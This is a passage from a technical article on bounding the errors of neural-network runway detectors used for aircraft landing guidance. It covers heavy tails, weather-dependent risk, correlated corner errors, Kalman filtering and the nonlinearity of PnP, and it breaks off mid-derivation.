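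The sum of many heavy-tailed errors can be slow to approach a Gaussian in its tails. For example, the sum of 100 independent Student-t errors with 5 degrees of freedom and the same scale is almost perfectly Gaussian near its centre. But it exceeds 5.33 of its own standard deviations more than ten times as often as a Gaussian does, because one very large error can push the sum that far.

The COCO results contradict the general claim. Camera noise, the pixel grid, lighting and approximation error also affect those detectors, but the detectors' errors are not Gaussian.

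### Why good calibration is not an overbound

A calibrated model predicts the right frequency of errors, on average, at the probability levels tested, but an overbound must also hold at levels no one has tested. A well-calibrated model can therefore still give an error bound that is too small at a probability of 10⁻⁷.

Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing σ by 20% to make the predictions fully calibrated on the validation images. This corrects an observed overconfidence but adds no margin for the unobserved tail. The average gap used in the COCO comparison is also insensitive to rare errors, by design. Klushyn and colleagues leave out the extreme levels because estimates there are unstable. If one keypoint in 1,000 were wildly wrong, the average gap would change by at most 0.1 percentage points.

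The next table shows how little we can infer about the far tail from the 99% level. All four errors have the same standard deviation, and the table lists their limits in multiples of it. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails.

| Error distribution | Exceeded once in 100 times | Exceeded once in 10 million times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 2.58 | 5.33 |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | 2.66 | 6.7 |
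| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 2.83 | 12 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 3.12 | 35 |

At the 99% level, the limits for the Gaussian and the Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom differ by only 10%, which is easy to miss on a calibration plot. At one in ten million, the Student-t limit is more than twice as large. For the COCO detectors, Klushyn and colleagues say only that all the fitted degrees of freedom exceed 2 "by a wide margin". This guarantees a finite variance but is consistent with any of the three Student-t rows. Even a precise estimate of the degrees of freedom would mainly describe the common errors, because they make up most of the fitted data.

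The amount of data sets a firmer limit. Suppose all 1,261 validation images were independent and none contained a gross error. If the true rate of gross errors were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹²⁶¹. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 2.4×10⁻³, so the data could rule out only rates above about one in 420 with 95% confidence. That rate is 24,000 times the 10⁻⁷ that satellite landing guidance uses. Counting the four corners separately would not help much, because fog, glare or an unusual runway can affect them all at once.

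The Airbus test set of roughly 100,000 images would lower the limit to about 3×10⁻⁵ if every image were independent, but successive images from one approach show the same runway in the same light. This dependence is clearest in the study by Fritsch and colleagues, whose 683 test images come from only 38 approaches. Even if no approach had contained a gross error, the data would only show that fewer than about 7.6% of approaches do. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ this way would take about 30 million independent approaches without a gross error.

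## Can one bound cover errors that change with the image?

The error statistics for runway detectors pool all the test images, but an aircraft flies each approach in one kind of weather and light. A bound that covers the pooled errors can be much too small for a particular approach.

### One bound, two kinds of weather

Suppose a detector's error in one coordinate of a runway corner is Gaussian with mean zero, and σ is 1 pixel in the 95% of images that are clear and 6 pixels in the 5% that are hazy. Over all images, the error exceeds +27.7 pixels once in ten million images. A Gaussian reaches that one-sided probability at 5.2σ, so a Gaussian that matches it at 27.7 pixels has a σ of about 5.3 pixels.

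Clear images practically never produce an error of 27.7 pixels, so nearly all the risk comes from the hazy ones. In haze, the probability that the error exceeds the limit is 10⁻⁷/0.05 = 2×10⁻⁶, 20 times the intended rate.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let w be the share of images taken in a bad condition, and let T(x) be the probability that an error exceeds x. Then

T(x) = w · T_bad(x) + (1 − w) · T_other(x) ≥ w · T_bad(x).

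The risk in the bad condition can therefore be up to 1/w times the overall risk, reaching that limit when the other conditions contribute none. A condition found in one image in 1,000 can have 1,000 times the intended risk, and one with a frequency below 10⁻⁷ could cause a dangerous error every time without exceeding the overall bound.

The table compares four ways to choose σ in the haze example, with each limit set at 5.2σ.

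| Choice of σ | Limit | Risk in haze | Risk over all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of all errors, 1.66 pixels | 8.6 pixels | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Fitted to all errors at 10⁻⁷, 5.3 pixels | 27.7 pixels | 2×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 pixels for every image | 31.2 pixels | 10⁻⁷ | 5×10⁻⁹ |
| 1 pixel in clear air, 6 in haze | 5.2 or 31.2 pixels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

A Gaussian would need a σ of 6 pixels to cover this mixture at every error size. That bound would also be safe for hazy images, but it makes the limit in clear air six times larger than necessary. A designer who checks the bound only down to a probability of 10⁻⁷ would choose a σ of only 5.3 pixels. Using separate bounds for clear and hazy images is the only choice that is both safe and tight, and it requires the software to detect whether the image is hazy.

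Averaging errors within a flight may not remove the effect of haze, because all the images from one approach may be hazy. Suppose the navigation software averages the errors from 100 images, and that the errors are independent once the weather is given. If each image independently had a 5% chance of being hazy, the average error would exceed 1.0 pixel about once in ten million times. If the whole approach is hazy, the average error has a σ of 0.6 pixels and exceeds 1.0 pixel almost 5% of the time. If one approach in 20 is hazy, the average error exceeds 1.0 pixel on about one approach in 400, so the limit fails even as an average over all flights.

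Klushyn and colleagues avoid smoothing or tracking corners from image to image because their navigation filter assumes that errors are uncorrelated over time. This keeps the software from adding correlation, but it doesn't remove correlation caused by the weather.

### Average risk and specific risk

An analyst who knows that an approach is hazy would calculate a risk of 2×10⁻⁶, while one who doesn't know would calculate 10⁻⁷. Which figure should the safety requirement apply to? Pullen, Walter and Enge, in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, distinguish average risk from specific risk. To calculate average risk, an analyst gives every unknown factor a probability distribution and combines the distributions. The 5.3-pixel bound meets the safety requirement if the requirement applies to average risk.

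Pullen and colleagues found no agreed definition of specific risk in aviation, so they defined it as the probability of an unsafe outcome assuming that every credible event someone could have known about is certain to occur, with each threat considered separately. In practice, an event is credible if its probability exceeds its share of the risk budget. Haze on 5% of approaches is credible and a pilot can see it, so calculating specific risk means assuming the haze is present. Under that assumption, the 5.3-pixel bound fails.

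Satellite landing systems have to meet the stricter standard. Pullen and colleagues trace it to deterministic safety rules from a time when flying was more dangerous, and partly credit it for aviation's later safety record. Another argument for the standard is that low risk on clear days does not protect passengers on a hazy approach. If the crew can know that conditions are bad, a risk figure that leaves out this knowledge understates the danger to those passengers.

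The stricter standard can require much larger σ values. A ground-based landing aid, for example, has to allow for an extreme ionospheric disturbance that could cause an error of 40 m on a Category I approach. Pullen and colleagues estimate that the probability of the necessary coincidences is almost certainly below 10⁻¹⁰ per approach. The ground station must nevertheless find every satellite geometry in which the worst-case error would exceed 28 m, then inflate its broadcast σ values until the protection level rules that geometry out. In a simulated day at Newark, the station had to at least double the σ for ionospheric differences most of the time.

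WAAS data from 2004 to 2010 show a similar margin. When the vertical error was at its largest in each quarter, the protection level averaged 5.4 times the error. Pullen and colleagues estimate that users who accept average risk could use protection levels two to five times smaller, and they recommend this for ships and road vehicles. They also object that work on a few peculiar worst cases diverts effort from other threats, such as several receivers failing from a common cause.

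These objections are strongest for very unlikely coincidences. They are little help to the designer of a camera system, because bad conditions for a camera include ordinary haze, low sun and darkness.

### How satellite systems handle changing errors

Satellite errors also change with conditions. Signals from a satellite near the horizon cross more atmosphere and pick up more reflections than signals from overhead. Designers therefore make σ depend on the satellite's elevation by sorting the collected errors into elevation bins and estimating a σ for each bin.

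A wide bin pools errors with different spreads, as in Shively's mixture. Suppose σ is 0.4 m in the lower half of a bin and 0.2 m in the upper half. The standard deviation for the whole bin is 0.32 m, so the 5.2σ limit is 1.64 m. Errors in the lower half exceed this limit about 200 times as often as intended. If the bin is narrow enough that σ only varies between 0.30 m and 0.33 m, errors in the worse half exceed the limit about three times as often as intended, and inflating the bound slightly is enough to correct this. But narrower bins hold fewer errors, which makes each estimate of σ less certain and the tail harder to observe.

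In *Synthesis of Empirical and Theoretical Approaches Toward the Establishment of GBAS σpr_gnd*, Pervan, Sayim and Khanafseh (2005) addressed this problem for the σ that a ground-based landing aid broadcasts for its own ranging errors. They developed an adaptive method of choosing the bins and a separate correction for seasonal changes, since the distribution of errors at a given elevation may change over the year. They then combined the measurements with theoretical models of signal reflections from the ground.

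Binning errors by elevation works for satellites partly because the elevation is reliable. The receiver calculates it from the satellite's orbit and its own approximate position, and a ranging error of a few metres has no noticeable effect on the result. Elevation is also a single number, and physics explains why it affects the error.

Images have no comparable label. Sorting them by ten distances, four levels of light, four levels of visibility and five types of runway surface would create 800 bins. The roughly 100,000 images in the Airbus test set would average 125 per bin, many of them from the same approach. Even then, nobody could be sure that these four factors were the right ones.

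Conditions can also vary within an image. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* gives the example of a photographed chessboard partly in shadow. A conventional corner detector makes different errors at corners in shadow, corners in good light and a corner next to an overexposed patch. The error is visible to the naked eye for about half of the detected corners. It also hardly changes when the detector runs again, so it is mostly a fixed bias that averaging repeated measurements would not remove. As a partial remedy, the paper describes an error model that calculates the expected spread from the brightness pattern around each corner. This works well for chessboard-like corners, but a different detector would need a different model.

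### A σ for every image

A neural network can predict σ for each image, which replaces the bins with a continuous function. If this σ were always right, it would give the last row of the haze table without a definition of haze.

A σ can be right only for a group of images, because a single image has no error distribution. A trained detector normally returns the same answer every time it processes the same image, so its error on that image is a single unknown number. Calibration tests treat all test images as one group. Specific risk requires much smaller groups, formed by any credible condition that the images share and that someone could know about.

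The usual way to combine images with different predictions is to divide each error r by the predicted σ, written σ̂, and look at the distribution of r/σ̂. For σ̂ to serve as a Gaussian bound with mean zero, the following must hold for every t ≥ 0 and every credible condition c:

P(r > tσ̂ given c) ≤ 1 − Φ(t) and P(r < −tσ̂ given c) ≤ 1 − Φ(t).

Calibration tests check inequalities close to these, but only for all images pooled and at moderate values of t. The conditions that matter most are those in which σ̂ is wrong.

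For example, suppose the network correctly predicts an error standard deviation of 1 pixel for clear images and 6 pixels for 99% of hazy ones. For the remaining 1% of hazy images, which is one image in 2,000 overall, it wrongly predicts 1 pixel. The share of errors outside the predicted 99% range rises only from 1.00% to 1.03%, too small a change to see on a calibration plot. But 19% of the errors on the wrongly predicted images exceed +5.2σ̂, so one error in 10,000 overall does, which is 1,000 times the intended rate.

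The designer could multiply every σ̂ by a safety factor, but this example needs a factor of 6, far more than the 20% increase that Valentin and colleagues suggested. The limit would then be 31 pixels for clear images and 187 pixels for hazy images with a correct σ̂. A fixed σ of 6 pixels would be just as safe and give a limit of 31 pixels for every image. The worst underestimate therefore limits how useful a predicted σ can be under a uniform safety factor.

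Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*, trained networks to output a bound directly. The networks take measurable conditions, not images, as input and return the mean and σ of a left and a right Gaussian. In one test, a network replaced a satellite system's 40-bin table for part of the ionospheric error. It used the same two quantities as the table, but as continuous inputs. The training loss penalises bounds that lie too far from the data, and its constraints require the paired inequalities, with a little excess mass, to hold at a finite set of probability levels.

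They used 100 evenly spaced levels, so the most extreme are near 1% and 99%. Extending the result to the probabilities in between, within a certified interval, requires three further assumptions about how smoothly the distributions behave. One of their simulations shows how a bound can fail further into the tail. A third of the errors came from a Gaussian with a mean of 5 and a σ of 4, and the learned right bound had a mean of 4.76 and a σ of 3.68. Because the bound's σ is smaller, the real tail probability exceeds the bound's for errors above about 17, which occur roughly once in 2,200 times. Where the bound gives a probability of one in ten million, the real probability is nearly four in ten million.

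The result can also depend on small details of training. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues lowered the target probabilities slightly as a safety margin. Multiplying them by 0.998 covered the tail, but multiplying them by 0.9995 left errors beyond the 1% level uncovered. They could tell because they knew the true distribution, which is unknown for runway images.

For real satellite errors whose conditions kept changing, they subtracted the predicted mean from each error, divided by the predicted σ, and checked the pooled results. This check can miss a bad condition by the same factor of 1/w. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the exact error coverage for every individual condition. When conditions vary continuously, a finite sample contains almost no exact repeats, so it cannot rule out much larger errors in some narrow range between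 the sampled conditions.

One could fill this gap by assuming, for instance, that errors change only gradually with distance or light. Physics supports such assumptions for satellites, but a small change in an image can sometimes cause a large change in a neural network's output, so the assumption would need separate evidence there.

### Fog at Charlotte

In the Airbus study, Klushyn and colleagues ran the detector on a landing in fog at Charlotte Douglas International Airport, in conditions they describe as different from those in the training data. The detector failed in several frames, and the predicted covariances (the σ values together with the correlation between the two coordinates) did not consistently reflect the failures.

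This single sequence shows that a σ calibrated on ordinary images does not necessarily grow when the detector fails. It cannot show how often such failures happen, and the study gives no failure rate for fog.

This happens because the network learned to predict σ from the detector's errors on the training images. In unfamiliar fog it has to extrapolate, and nothing in the training requires the extrapolated σ to be conservative. Rescaling σ on held-out images from the same dataset doesn't help, because they were taken in the same conditions as the training images.

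Besides affecting the protection level, an underestimated σ distorts how measurements are weighted. PnP weights corners by 1/σ², so a corner with a real σ of 6 pixels and a predicted σ of 1 pixel gets 36 times the weight it should. If σ is underestimated for all the corners, the navigation filter gives too much weight to the camera compared with the other sensors. Klushyn and colleagues warn against treating the predicted covariances as a complete safety signal and call for additional safeguards, such as monitoring the input images or checking integrity across the whole navigation system.

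### Restricting or recognising the conditions

The most direct remedy is to set a worst-case σ for each operating condition, such as 1 pixel for clear air and 6 pixels for haze. The software must then recognise the condition reliably. If it misclassifies a hazy image as clear, the limit is 5.2 pixels and the error exceeds it 19% of the time. To keep the risk from misclassification in haze below 10⁻⁷, the software can misclassify at most about one hazy image in two million. Visibility instruments at the airport could identify the condition independently of the network, but they would not detect glare on the lens or worn runway markings.

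A designer can instead forbid the system's use in bad conditions, so that the bound needs to hold only in the permitted ones. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, developed an algorithm that searches for such limits. They tested it on a simulated landing that starts 2.3 km from touchdown and also relies on a keypoint network and PnP. The algorithm works as follows:

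1. Start with a wide range of conditions, such as different light levels and sun angles.
2. Sample aircraft positions and conditions, and record the position that the vision system estimates in each case.
3. Fit a region around the typical estimate for each true position, large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
4. Check mathematically whether the aircraft would still converge to within 3.6 m of its intended path if the estimate could be anywhere in that region.
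5. If not, remove some of the conditions and repeat from step 2.

The algorithm found acceptable sets of conditions both for computer-generated scenes and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow. These sets had irregular shapes, so separate limits on each factor could not describe them. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied an earlier version of the method to a similar landing system, and it identified a low sun as a possible danger.

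The check in step 4 assumes that the region contains every estimate, but the data can only show that it contains most of them. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the real share is no more than ε below the observed share, the method requires

n = −ln(δ)/(2ε²)

samples. For 95% confidence and ε = 1%, that is about 15,000 samples. For ε = 10⁻⁷, it is 150 trillion. This formula is inefficient for rare errors, and the failure-free test described earlier needs only about 30 million. In both cases, however, the result is an average over the sampled positions and conditions. It is a statement about average risk within the permitted set, and a bad condition inside that set can still have up to 1/w times the risk.

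Operating limits also require a way to tell whether current conditions fall within them. A light level of 0.6 in a simulator does not correspond directly to anything a pilot can measure, and a factor the designer left out, such as fog, has no limit at all. Strict limits also make the system less useful. In the example, a camera that is not allowed to operate in haze is unavailable on 5% of approaches, which may be when the crew most needs guidance.

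Detecting unfamiliar images could catch conditions that nobody listed. A second algorithm compares each image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data and rejects the image if it looks too different. This might have caught the fog at Charlotte. However, the check can reject images that would not have caused large errors and miss familiar conditions that do. In the haze example, haze can be common in the training data and still produce errors six times larger.

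The detector's miss rate then becomes part of the safety argument. Suppose a dangerous error occurs on one foggy approach in ten and is no more likely when the detector misses the fog. If fog affects one approach in 100, the detector can miss one foggy approach in 10,000 under average risk. Under specific risk, which treats the fog as certain, it can miss only one in a million. Demonstrating the first rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent foggy approaches without a miss, and the second would take about three million. The result would apply only to fog like that in the test.

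## Does a bound on pixel errors carry over to aircraft position?

Even a perfect bound on every corner coordinate would be in pixels, while the alert limit is in metres. For satellite navigation, the overbounding theorems turn a bound on range errors into a bound on position error, but only if the position error is a weighted sum of independent errors. With a camera, the corner errors may not be independent, because they come from one image and one network, and the position error may not be a weighted sum of them, because PnP is linear only close to the solution.

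### Corners that move together

Suppose each of the eight corner coordinates has a Gaussian error with σ = 1 pixel, and each contributes to the position error with a weight of 1, so the combined error is their sum. If the eight errors are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is √8 ≈ 2.8 pixels. If they are always equal, the standard deviation is 8 pixels, and the square-root formula gives a protection level that is too small by a factor of 2.8.

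Even a much weaker correlation matters. If the errors in every pair of coordinates have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the sum is 8 + 56ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.7 pixels, and the sum exceeds the limit for independent errors about four times in 100,000 instead of once in ten million. Such a small correlation is hard to measure, because with one independent sample from each of 38 approaches, as in the keyline study, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.16.

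A single cause can misplace several runway corners at once. Motion blur can shift the whole runway in the image, and a network that mistakes a painted line for the end of the pavement will probably misplace both corners at that end. Whether a shared error does harm depends on its direction. If all the corners move to the right, the errors at the left and right edges largely cancel in the distance estimate, and the shift looks like a slight turn of the aircraft. If glare pushes the two edges apart, the runway looks wider and the aircraft seems closer to it than it is.

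A designer therefore needs to know the 28 correlations between the eight coordinates. Klushyn and colleagues predict the correlation between the two coordinates of each corner, and Bruvik and colleagues allow for it, but both set the other 24 to zero. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) points out that PnP can use a full covariance matrix as easily as separate variances, provided that someone supplies it.

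Shared errors also limit how much extra keypoints help. Averaging 20 independent errors instead of 4 reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 2.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the factor is only 1.5, and the standard deviation stays above about a third of its single-point value however many keypoints are used.

A designer who knows nothing about the dependence can use the union bound. If the error in coordinate i is larger than Lᵢ with a probability of at most αᵢ, then

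P(|Σ sᵢrᵢ| > Σ|sᵢ|Lᵢ) ≤ Σ αᵢ.

This holds because the sum can exceed the total of the limits only if at least one coordinate exceeds its own limit, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the coordinates' separate probabilities of exceeding their limits. For a total risk of 10⁻⁷, each of the eight coordinates gets a risk of 1.25×10⁻⁸, which puts its limit at 5.69σ. The table gives the resulting limits for the sum.

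| What the designer knows about the eight errors | Limit for their sum |
| --- | --- |
| Independent Gaussians | 15.1 pixels |
| Jointly Gaussian, every correlation 0.1 | 19.6 pixels |
| Jointly Gaussian, correlations unknown | 42.6 pixels |
| Each Gaussian, dependence unknown | 45.5 pixels |

The union bound requires only one tail probability for each coordinate, so the error distributions don't have to be symmetric or single-peaked, and they don't have to be compared in full. It would also have been safe for the coin-toss errors, where the tail check failed. However, the protection level is three times as large as under independence, and someone still has to establish a tail probability of about 10⁻⁸ for every coordinate.

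### Symmetric overbounding

*Symmetric overbounding of correlated errors* (Rife and Gebre-Egziabher, 2006) presents a theorem for an intermediate case between independence and completely unknown dependence, in which the errors are dependent in one particular way. Rife and Gebre-Egziabher developed it for correlated time series from satellites, but it applies to any set of errors, including those in the eight coordinates of one image.

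The theorem starts from a set of underlying errors ζ that is spherically symmetric, which means that the joint density depends only on √(ζ₁² + … + ζₙ²) and no direction is special. The real errors must be linear mixtures of these. A weighted sum of the real errors is then a weighted sum of the underlying ones too, and because every direction is alike, all such sums have the same shape and differ only in their spread. An overbound for a single coordinate therefore becomes an overbound for the position error once the designer stretches it by the factor

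(standard deviation of the position error) / (standard deviation of the coordinate).

The designer does not have to know the mixture. If the standard deviations of the sum and of the single coordinate are uncertain, using an upper bound for the sum and a lower bound for the coordinate keeps the result safe. For example, suppose the error in one coordinate has a Gaussian overbound with σ = 1.5 pixels and a true standard deviation of at least 0.8 pixels, and the sum has a standard deviation of at most 4 pixels. The overbound for the sum then has σ = 1.5 × 4/0.8 = 7.5 pixels, and the protection level is 40 pixels.

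Errors of this kind are called elliptical, because their contours of equal density are ellipses. Some keypoint errors could be elliptical. For example, if haze multiplies the spread of all eight Gaussian errors by six and leaves their correlations unchanged, the combined errors from clear and hazy images are elliptical. The elliptical assumption also accounts for the tendency of errors at all the corners to be large at once. It rules out independent errors unless they are Gaussian, because only Gaussian errors can be both independent and spherically symmetric.

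Elliptical symmetry is a reasonable model of errors from blur and haze, but not of errors from confusing one feature with another, which matter most at the 10⁻⁷ level. If one corner jumps 60 pixels to a taxiway edge while the other three stay put, the coordinate that jumped has a tail that the others lack. Klushyn and colleagues fit a separate tail parameter to each type of keypoint in their Student-t model of errors on people, and any real difference between those parameters would rule out a common spherical source. Langel, García Crespillo and Joerger (2020), in *Overbounding Sequential Estimation Errors Due to Non-Gaussian Correlated Noise*, suggest testing data for elliptical shape. The result of such a test depends mostly on common errors, so it would probably miss a jump that occurs in one image out of 10,000.

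### Why successive images do not average out

A Kalman filter combines measurements from the many images a camera takes during an approach, which can partly average out their errors. It predicts the position from earlier measurements and corrects the prediction with each new one, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller stated variance. The filter usually assumes that errors are uncorrelated over time, but Valentin and colleagues noted in a 2024 study that this is typically untrue of a computer vision model running at a high frame rate, because consecutive images are almost identical.

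A camera taking 30 images a second produces 300 position errors in ten seconds. If these errors were independent, each with standard deviation σ, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.058σ. If the correlation between two errors instead decayed exponentially with the time between them, with a time constant of five seconds, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.75σ, 13 times as large. A limit on the average error that assumed independence and was set for a risk of 10⁻⁷ would then be exceeded about two times in three.

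Valentin and colleagues suggest either using only images taken far enough apart or including a model of the correlation in the filter. In the example, waiting 15 seconds between images reduces the correlation to 5% and leaves ten images in a 150-second approach. They also ran a Kalman filter on one approach, where it halved the stated uncertainty and remained calibrated. That is encouraging, but one approach gives only one sample of any error that lasts throughout it.

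The second remedy requires a bound on the correlation, because nobody knows it exactly. Assuming the strongest plausible correlation seems cautious, but Langel, Joerger and colleagues, in *A New Look at Bounding Integrity Risk*, report that this intuition is wrong. A formula for two measurements shows why. Jada and Joerger (2025), in *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation*, consider an estimate whose error is a₀v₀ + a₁v₁, where v₀ and v₁ are measurement errors at two times, each with variance σ². The variance of the estimate is

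σ²(a₀² + a₁²) + 2a₀a₁r,

where r is the autocorrelation, the average of the product v₀v₁. For an average position both weights are positive, and a larger r makes matters worse. For a speed, which is a difference between two positions, the weights have opposite signs and a larger r helps. A filter estimates both. The autocorrelation method therefore sets an upper and a lower limit on r for every time lag and uses whichever is worse for each pair of weights. It has to store weights for all past measurements, so it becomes impractical for a long run of images.

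Frequency-domain overbounding avoids the storage. Any error series can be split into slow and fast components, and its power spectrum S(ω) gives the variance at each frequency ω. A filter in steady state multiplies the component at each frequency by some factor H(ω), so the variance of its output is

∫ |H(ω)|² S(ω) dω.

Since |H(ω)|² is never negative, a model whose spectrum is at least as high as the real one at every frequency cannot understate the variance. Langel, Garcia Crespillo and Joerger proved a version of this result for Kalman filters that run for a limited time in *A New Approach for Modeling Correlated Gaussian Errors using Frequency Domain Overbounding*. The designer can then replace a complicated correlation with a simple exponential one by inflating the variance somewhat. In the team's later simulation, a satellite error with a true variance of 1.0 m² needed a model with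 a variance of 1.21 m² and a time constant of 75 seconds.

Jada and Joerger tried both approaches on a day of GPS reflection errors, recorded on the roof of a parked car in Tucson. They scaled the errors to a standard deviation of about 1, then cut the record into 904 ten-minute series. The existing spectral method gave a model with σ = 2.2. Their refinement, which bounds the distribution of the spectra from the separate series, reduced σ to 1.35. The existing autocorrelation method had no valid lower limit, because some of the measured autocorrelations were negative and the exponential model can't take negative values.

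A bound on the variance is enough only if the errors are Gaussian. In the 2020 simulation, Langel and colleagues replaced one Gaussian error with a Student-t error with 12 degrees of freedom and ran the filter 20 million times. The spectral bound alone failed in the tails, but it held when combined with symmetric overbounding. The Gaussian overbound came from 40 million simulated errors and needed a variance of 2.72 m² for an error whose real variance was 1 m². No Gaussian covers a Student-t error at every distance, so even this result holds only down to roughly the probabilities that the simulation could reach.

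To use these methods on a network, a designer would need to know three things about its errors. First, the errors would have to be stationary, meaning that their variance and correlation pattern stay the same while the filter runs. Jada and Joerger achieved this approximately by dividing each error by a σ that depends on the satellite's elevation. On an approach, the runway grows from a small patch to most of the image, so the designer would have to divide by the network's own σ and trust that it is accurate. Second, the designer would need an upper limit on the slow part of the error spectrum. An offset that lasts a whole approach provides only one sample per approach, however many images the camera takes. The Airbus recordings cover whole approaches and could supply the necessary series, but the published calibration tests pool individual images. Third, the method of Langel and colleagues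 requires the separate error series to be independent of one another, which they are not if the errors at the runway corners move together.

### From pixels to metres

Independent, symmetric pixel errors can still produce a lopsided position error, because PnP inverts perspective. In an example that estimates only distance, a camera with a focal length of 2,500 pixels views a 40 m wide runway head-on. At a distance of Z metres, the runway appears 100,000/Z pixels wide, so it measures 20 pixels at 5 km. A linear approximation at that point treats each pixel of width as 250 m of distance.

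| Error in the measured width | Linear approximation | If the runway looks too wide | If the runway looks too narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 pixel | 250 m | 238 m too close | 263 m too far |
| 5 pixels | 1,250 m | 1,000 m too close | 1,667 m too far |
| 10 pixels | 2,500 m | 1,667 m too close | 5,000 m too far |

An error that is +5 or −5 pixels with equal probability has a mean of zero, but it makes the estimated distance 333 m too long on average. Smaller errors cause a smaller bias. If each edge has an independent error with σ = 1 pixel, the estimated distance has a standard deviation of about 350 m and a bias of about 25 m. Averaging the distances from 300 independent images would reduce the standard deviation to about 20 m, but the bias would still be about 25 m.

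The linear protection level fails on the side where the errors are smaller. The software has to linearise at its estimated position because it doesn't know the true one. When the runway looks 6 pixels too wide, the software puts the aircraft at 3,846 m, which is 1,154 m too close. At that distance, one pixel of width corresponds to only 148 m, so the protection level is 1,114 m, which is less than the error. With σ = 1 pixel for each edge, failures like this occur about 19 times in a million, or 190 times the permitted rate.

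In one dimension, this is easy to fix. The limit on the width error is 7.5 pixels, so a measured width of 26 pixels means a true width between 18.5 and 33.5 pixels. The distance is then between about 2,980 m and 5,420 m, which includes the true 5,000 m. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, do the equivalent for a full pose. Their method draws a region around each keypoint so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, every true keypoint lies inside its region. It then finds the set of all poses that would place every keypoint inside its region. This set contains the true pose with the same probability, without any linear approximation. An optimisation method bounds the largest position and rotation errors within the set.

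Valentin and colleagues (2024) compared a linear method with two that draw random samples, one of which repeatedly adds simulated noise to the corners and solves PnP again. The linear method was about a hundred times faster and usually well calibrated, but it was overconfident in some scenarios. Sampling accounts for the curvature and can represent several separate solutions. But the usual 100 to 500 samples are too few to characterize an event with a probability of 10⁻⁷, and fitting a Gaussian to them again assumes the shape of the tail.

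More than one pose may fit the same corners. With three visible corners, the PnP equations can have up to four exact solutions. A fourth corner normally leaves one, but with noisy pixels a second pose may fit almost as well. If the software picks the wrong pose, the position error depends little on σ. Valentin and colleagues also warn that PnP becomes very sensitive to small pixel errors at low altitude, where a landing system has the least room for error.

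An inertial sensor can remove most of the ambiguity by supplying the aircraft's orientation. Klushyn and colleagues note that PnP then has only three unknowns and can work with as few as two corners. But the sensor introduces another error that all the corners share. If its pitch is wrong by 0.05°, all four corners appear about 2 pixels too high or too low, which at 5 km corresponds to a height error of more than 4 m.

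### Good pixels, worse positions

Of these studies, only the Airbus study reports the effect on real landings. Klushyn and colleagues offer two explanations for why its position spreads were less well calibrated than its pixel spreads.

The linear approximation is less accurate at long range, where the runway covers few pixels and small image errors turn into large and uneven position errors, as in the 5 km example. The calculation also treats the camera as perfectly calibrated. A focal length that is wrong by 1% makes the distance wrong by 1%, or 50 m at 5 km, in every image from that camera. A better σ for the corners cannot correct this, because the error comes from the calibration rather than the predicted corner positions.

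These explanations are plausible, but the study does not measure how much each contributes. Dependence between the corners is a third possible explanation, since the same calculation sets the correlations between them to zero. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that closing the gap would require calibrating the whole chain from image to position, which they leave to future work.

### Bounding the position error directly

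A designer could overbound the measured position errors directly instead of starting from pixel errors. The Airbus dataset includes reference positions, so it could supply these measurements. The measured errors already include the effects of dependence between corners, the curvature of PnP, wrong solutions, camera calibration and any mistake in the surveyed runway coordinates, so the designer needs no theorem to account for them.

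Position errors are difficult to bound directly because they depend on the geometry. In the width example, one pixel of error corresponds to Z²/(fW) metres, where f is the focal length and W the width of the runway. This is 250 m at 5 km and 10 m at 1 km, and halving the focal length or the runway's width doubles both figures. A position bound that holds for wide runways can therefore fail on a narrow one, even if the network is equally accurate on both. Satellite navigation designers avoid this problem by bounding the range errors and letting the receiver apply the current weights sᵢ, and a pixel bound has the same advantage.

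As a compromise, the designer could divide each position error by the σ that the linear formula predicts for it, and overbound the ratio. Dividing removes most of the effect of distance and runway size, so the overbound only has to cover what the formula gets wrong. But the formula's errors also depend on geometry. Curvature matters most at long range, and a wrong focal length affects one camera on every approach. Pooling the ratios would hide a bad combination of range and camera, just as pooling pixel errors hides the effect of haze.

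Filtering makes direct bounding even harder. Langel and colleagues observe that a Kalman filter's error at any moment depends on every earlier geometry, and they call it intractable to characterise the error for all possible histories. Direct bounding is more realistic for positions that each come from a single image.

The evidence is also harder to share between sites. A runway with 500 landings a day would take 164 years to provide the 30 million failure-free approaches that a rate of 10⁻⁷ requires. Combining data from many runways reduces that time, but only if the designer can show that the next runway, camera and approach path will produce errors no worse than those in the sample.

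## Which conservative bounds can still be built for a neural estimator?

A designer who cannot measure the far tail of a detector's errors can still bound them, but must accept either a much larger protection level or an assumption that the data do not yet support. The runway case simulated by Bruvik and colleagues can be used to compare these options in metres. In this case, a camera with 4,000 × 3,000 pixels and a focal length of about 7,350 pixels is 150 m above the ground and 1 km before a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long. Each image coordinate of each runway corner has a Gaussian error with σ = 1 pixel.

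### One wide Gaussian

A network that can only mark points inside the image cannot be wrong by more than the size of the image. With this hard limit, some Gaussian always covers the whole tail, if necessary with a bias to allow for an off-centre distribution. Let Q(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds z. If the error exceeds d pixels on one side with probability p, the Gaussian needs

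σ ≥ d / Q⁻¹(p).

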